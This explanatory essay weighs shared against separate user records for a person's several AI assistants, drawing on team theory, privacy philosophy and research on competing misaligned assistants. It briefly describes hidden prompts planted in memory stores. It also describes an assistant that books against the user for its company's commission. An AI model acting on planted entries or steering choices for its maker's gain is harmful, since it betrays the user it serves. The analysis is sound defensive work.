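| How the assistants decide | Average value |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own records | 6.72 |
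| Both always plan for evenings | 9.00 |
| One decides and tells the other | 9.60 |
| They pool all their evidence | 9.60 |

When each assistant follows its own records, both are right in 64% of weeks and both are wrong in 4%. In the other 32%, only one is right, and the tutor arrives while Mara is busy. The assistants would do better by always choosing evenings, even though this ignores all the evidence, unless each was right more than about 95% of the time.

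The last two rows are equal because a second source of the same reliability never outweighs the first. If the two agree, the second changes nothing, and if they differ, each is equally likely to be right. Pooling would help if there were a third source, or if the assistants had stronger evidence in some weeks than in others. In this example, though, the assistants need to exchange only a plan.

Supporters of a shared record can reply that without one, the assistants would have to exchange a message for every plan, and they won't always have time. If a client cancels at short notice, an assistant that has the same information as the other can often predict what the other will do. This is an advantage for tasks that the assistants carry out together every day, but it is small for a weekly lesson.

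Team theory also assumes a common goal. *Incentives in Teams* considers an organisation whose payoff function reflects the goals of its head, as Mara would like hers to be reflected. But suppose the home assistant's company earns a commission from tutors who work in the mornings. The home assistant could book a morning before the work assistant booked anything, and the work assistant would then have to accept an 8 to avoid a 0. The need to coordinate therefore gives power to whichever assistant commits first. Radner places team theory between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games, and Mara's problem becomes a game once the assistants have different goals.

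### Different sides for different people

"Why Privacy Is Important" (1975), by the philosopher James Rachels, gives a reason to keep some records apart. Rachels argues that a relationship is the kind it is partly because of what people know about each other and how they behave together. Mara wants to keep her different kinds of relationships different, so on this view she needs some control over who learns what. *Why We Care about Privacy*, which summarises his view, gives the example that people discuss quite different things with a spouse than with an employer.

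In the 1950s, the sociologist Erving Goffman described how people exercise this control through "audience segregation", which means keeping those who see them in one role from seeing them in another. Some French Canadian priests, for example, liked to swim with friends but preferred not to swim with parishioners, because the familiarity of the beach didn't suit the distance their parish expected. Goffman thought audiences benefit too, since city life would be hard to bear if every contact involved sharing personal troubles.

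Rachels rejected the objection that showing different sides to different people is hypocritical, arguing that the differences are part of the relationships. If Mara is formal with a client and silly with her sister, she isn't pretending with either of them.

The objection that an assistant isn't an audience is harder to answer. Mara has no relationship with her calendar program to protect, and a program could store everything about her and still show each person only what suits the setting. But other people often have access to an assistant's records, as an employer might with her work assistant. An assistant also acts towards other people on her behalf, and its choices can reveal information about her that it never states, as the UMPeek attack showed.

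Goffman also noticed that some damaging facts stay harmless because nobody has collected them in a usable form. For instance, a newspaper editor might refuse a survey of readers so that no one could prove how few there were. A merged user model would collect facts in this way, and combining harmless records can make them revealing.

This argument concerns relationships, while contextual integrity concerns the norms under which information flows, but both support keeping a boundary between settings. Neither justifies letting two travel programs hold conflicting information about Mara's seat or keeping a false record.

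### One mistake in every assistant

If all the assistants rely on one record, a mistake in it affects them all. Engineers call such a part a single point of failure. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose any record of a given fact has a 10% chance of being wrong, and separate records go wrong independently:

| | Three separate records | One shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of assistants with the mistake | 0.3 | 0.3 |
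| Chance that at least one has it | 27% | 10% |
| Chance that all three have it | 0.1% | 10% |

Sharing a record changes how mistakes are spread among the assistants, but not how many assistants are mistaken on average. One assistant that doesn't know about a nut allergy is enough to order the wrong meal, so a shared record with a 10% chance of error is better than separate records with a 27% chance that at least one is wrong. For the date of the Lisbon meeting, separate records are better, because a calendar with the right date can reveal that the travel program has booked the wrong day. In practice the difference would be smaller, since separate assistants often make the same mistakes.

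The risk of deliberate manipulation is a clearer reason to keep records separate. Suppose each of the three assistants has a 10% chance of accepting a planted entry, such as a hidden prompt in a "Summarize with AI" button. With separate records, an attacker who tries all three will affect 0.3 assistants on average. If all three can write to a shared record, there is a 27% chance that at least one accepts the entry. All three then act on it, so the average rises to 0.81.

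One well-guarded store may still be safer than three poorly guarded ones. If requiring Mara's approval for every change cut the chance of a successful attack to 2%, the average number of assistants affected would fall to 0.06. But this depends on her reading each request carefully, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows.

### Why a second opinion can help

If Mara's assistants have different aims, she may be able to play them off against each other. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can sometimes get the benefits of a perfectly aligned assistant from several misaligned ones.

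Their main condition is that the user's utility function lies in or near the *convex hull* of the assistants' utility functions. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those functions, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For two assistants, the condition is:

**Mara's value ≈ weight of A × A's value + weight of B × B's value + a constant**

The approximation has to hold for every action and every state of the world, with an error of at most ε.

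Suppose Mara gives cost and comfort equal weight, 0.5 each. Assistant A gives cost 0.9 and comfort 0.1, and assistant B gives cost 0.2 and comfort 0.8. Neither is close to her, but 3/7 of A plus 4/7 of B gives 0.5 for cost and 0.5 for comfort, so she lies exactly in their convex hull. If three flights have the following scores out of 10 for cheapness and comfort, the values are:

| Flight | Cheapness | Comfort | Value to Mara | Value to A | Value to B |
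|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:10 | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 8:00 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 9:30 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |

The 8:00 flight is best for Mara, although it is neither assistant's favourite. Suppose she follows whichever assistant serves her better. If she would otherwise take the 6:10, B can get her to switch by recommending the 8:00, which raises B's value from 3.6 to 7.2. If she would otherwise take the 9:30, A has the same kind of reason to recommend the 8:00. Once one of them recommends it, neither can gain by recommending a flight she likes less, because she would ignore that recommendation.

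This works even if nobody knows the weights, because Mara's value is a weighted average of the assistants' values. Any change that raises the average must raise at least one assistant's value, and that assistant has a reason to offer it.

Collina and colleagues study Nash equilibria, in which no company can do better by changing only its own assistant. They prove three results:

- **Mara consults every assistant.** If a perfectly aligned assistant could teach her the best action, she does almost as well in every equilibrium, losing at most 2ε.
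- **Mara follows simple rules.** She honestly reports how good she thinks each option is, then chooses by the softmax rule. A perfectly aligned assistant now has to be able to teach her only roughly how good each option is.
- **Mara tries every assistant and then uses only the best one.** She loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned assistant, without further assumptions about what it could teach her.

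The second result adds a loss from her occasional wrong choices. This loss is at most the natural logarithm of the number of options, divided by her consistency. With three options and a consistency of 20, the maximum is about 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee also requires her information and the assistants' to overlap in a certain way. It wouldn't cover a case like the laptop example, where each fact was useless without the other.

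### What the simulations tested

Collina and colleagues first tested whether the convex hull condition is realistic. They wrote one prompt to represent a user's moral views and had a language model rephrase it 100 times to create 100 imperfect assistants. All of them rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single assistant. In a similar test with average film ratings from real people, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1.

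A simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single assistant, so Mara couldn't get the same benefit by averaging her assistants' advice. On real opinion surveys, weighted combinations of up to nine language models also matched individual people better than the best single model did.

The researchers then simulated the competition itself, with up to six assistants and small tables of values. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second assistant improved the user's result significantly. These simulations had only one round of communication, and the user had no private information.

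### When a second opinion fails

The guarantee weakens if the assistants err in the same direction. Suppose B gives cost a weight of 0.8 and comfort 0.2, while A still gives cost 0.9. Every weighted average of the two gives cost at least 0.8, so none matches Mara's 0.5. B now scores the 6:10 at 8.4 and the 8:00 at 7.8, and A also prefers the 6:10. Neither has a reason to mention the 8:00, so Mara gets a flight worth 6.0 to her instead of one worth 7.5.

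Asking several assistants isn't enough either, because they have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer presents all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones as innocent, which is just credible enough for the judge to acquit them. The judge then reaches the right verdict in two thirds of cases, the same share as if the judge had convicted everyone.

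Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that companies find an equilibrium of a very complex game, that each company fixes its assistant's behaviour in advance, and that the user draws the right conclusions from what the assistants tell her. The researchers note that other models may become more relevant as agents carry more information from one session to the next, which Mara's assistants already do.

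### From different aims to different records

The theorem is about what assistants want, while most of the conflicts in Mara's records come from what assistants believe about her, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to those conflicts. An assistant that wants to please Mara but wrongly believes that she gives cost a weight of 0.9 might behave much like assistant A. In the theorem, however, A can work out which advice Mara would follow, which requires knowing what she wants. An assistant with a mistaken user model would misjudge which advice she would follow. If it learned from her refusals, it would no longer need competition to correct it.

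The theory does offer some support for keeping separate records, because separate mistakes are more likely to fall on both sides of the truth. Collina and colleagues prove that if assistants' utility functions are independent and correct on average, a large enough group will satisfy the condition even with equal weights. For three flights and two possible states of the world, their formula requires about 275 assistants to be 95% sure of an error of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer may be enough with better weights, but Mara has only three. If all three read "takes the cheapest flight, whatever the hour" from one store, their errors will probably all point the same way, and adding more assistants that read from it probably wouldn't change that.

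A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers markets with many users. It compares companies that can tailor their assistants to each user with companies that must offer everyone the same one. If companies can tailor their assistants, a condition similar to the convex hull condition protects every user in every equilibrium, but without tailoring, everyone can end up uninformed even when that condition holds.

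In one example, two users need the same information. One company gains a little if the first user learns it but loses more if the second does. The same is true of the other company, with the users swapped. If the companies can tailor their assistants to each user, each company informs the user it gains from informing. If they can't, informing one user means informing both, so both companies stay silent.

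This result supports user models, since an assistant can't tailor its behaviour to Mara without one. It doesn't support conflicting user models, because several companies could read the same accurate record and still compete to serve her. She needs more than one company for a second opinion about the companies' aims, and more than one record for a second opinion about the facts.

### Sharing less than everything

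Some designs fall between a single shared record and complete separation. In one, the assistants share a small core of safety facts and firm constraints but keep separate records for each setting. In another, they agree on actions without changing their records.

| Argument | Small shared core | Agreement on actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistake once | For facts in the core | No |
| Inspect one record | For facts in the core | No |
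| Coordinate | Only where a constraint settles the plan | Yes |
| Keep different sides apart | Mostly | Mostly, though plans give clues |
| Keep one mistake from affecting every assistant | Outside the core | Mostly, though a bad plan affects everyone involved |
| Get a second opinion | Outside the core | Yes, if Mara sees the advice before the assistants settle on a plan |

The shared core works best for facts that hold in every setting and whose absence from even one assistant could cause harm. A nut allergy belongs in the core, but "likes early starts" meets neither condition. Mara can also share a constraint, such as "not free on Thursdays from four to six", without giving the reason.

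A mistake in the core would reach every assistant, so Mara should confirm each entry herself, which is practical only if the list stays short. Companies may push to add more, because every new entry makes their assistants more useful. Until she has checked a possible nut allergy, the assistants should act as if she has it, since avoiding nuts for a week is far less harmful than a reaction.

Agreeing on actions works well for the Portuguese lessons. Mara could let the home assistant choose the time and have the work assistant keep it free. The work assistant would learn "Tuesday at six", but not why. In the example, this gave as good a result as pooling all the evidence.

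However, assistants that agree on a plan for different reasons may stop agreeing when circumstances change, as the work assistant and the travel program did when the strike began. They may also keep a poor plan because neither can improve it alone. Occasionally asking Mara whether Tuesdays still suit her would help with both problems.

If the assistants settle their differences before Mara sees them, she gets one consistent plan but loses a second opinion, because she never learns that they disagreed. That is fine for a lesson she can reschedule, but she should see both recommendations before making a non-refundable booking.

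The two designs can work together, with a short core for safety and messages about plans for everything else. She would still have to repeat some work, such as correcting "avoids mornings" in two assistants if both had recorded it as a general rule.
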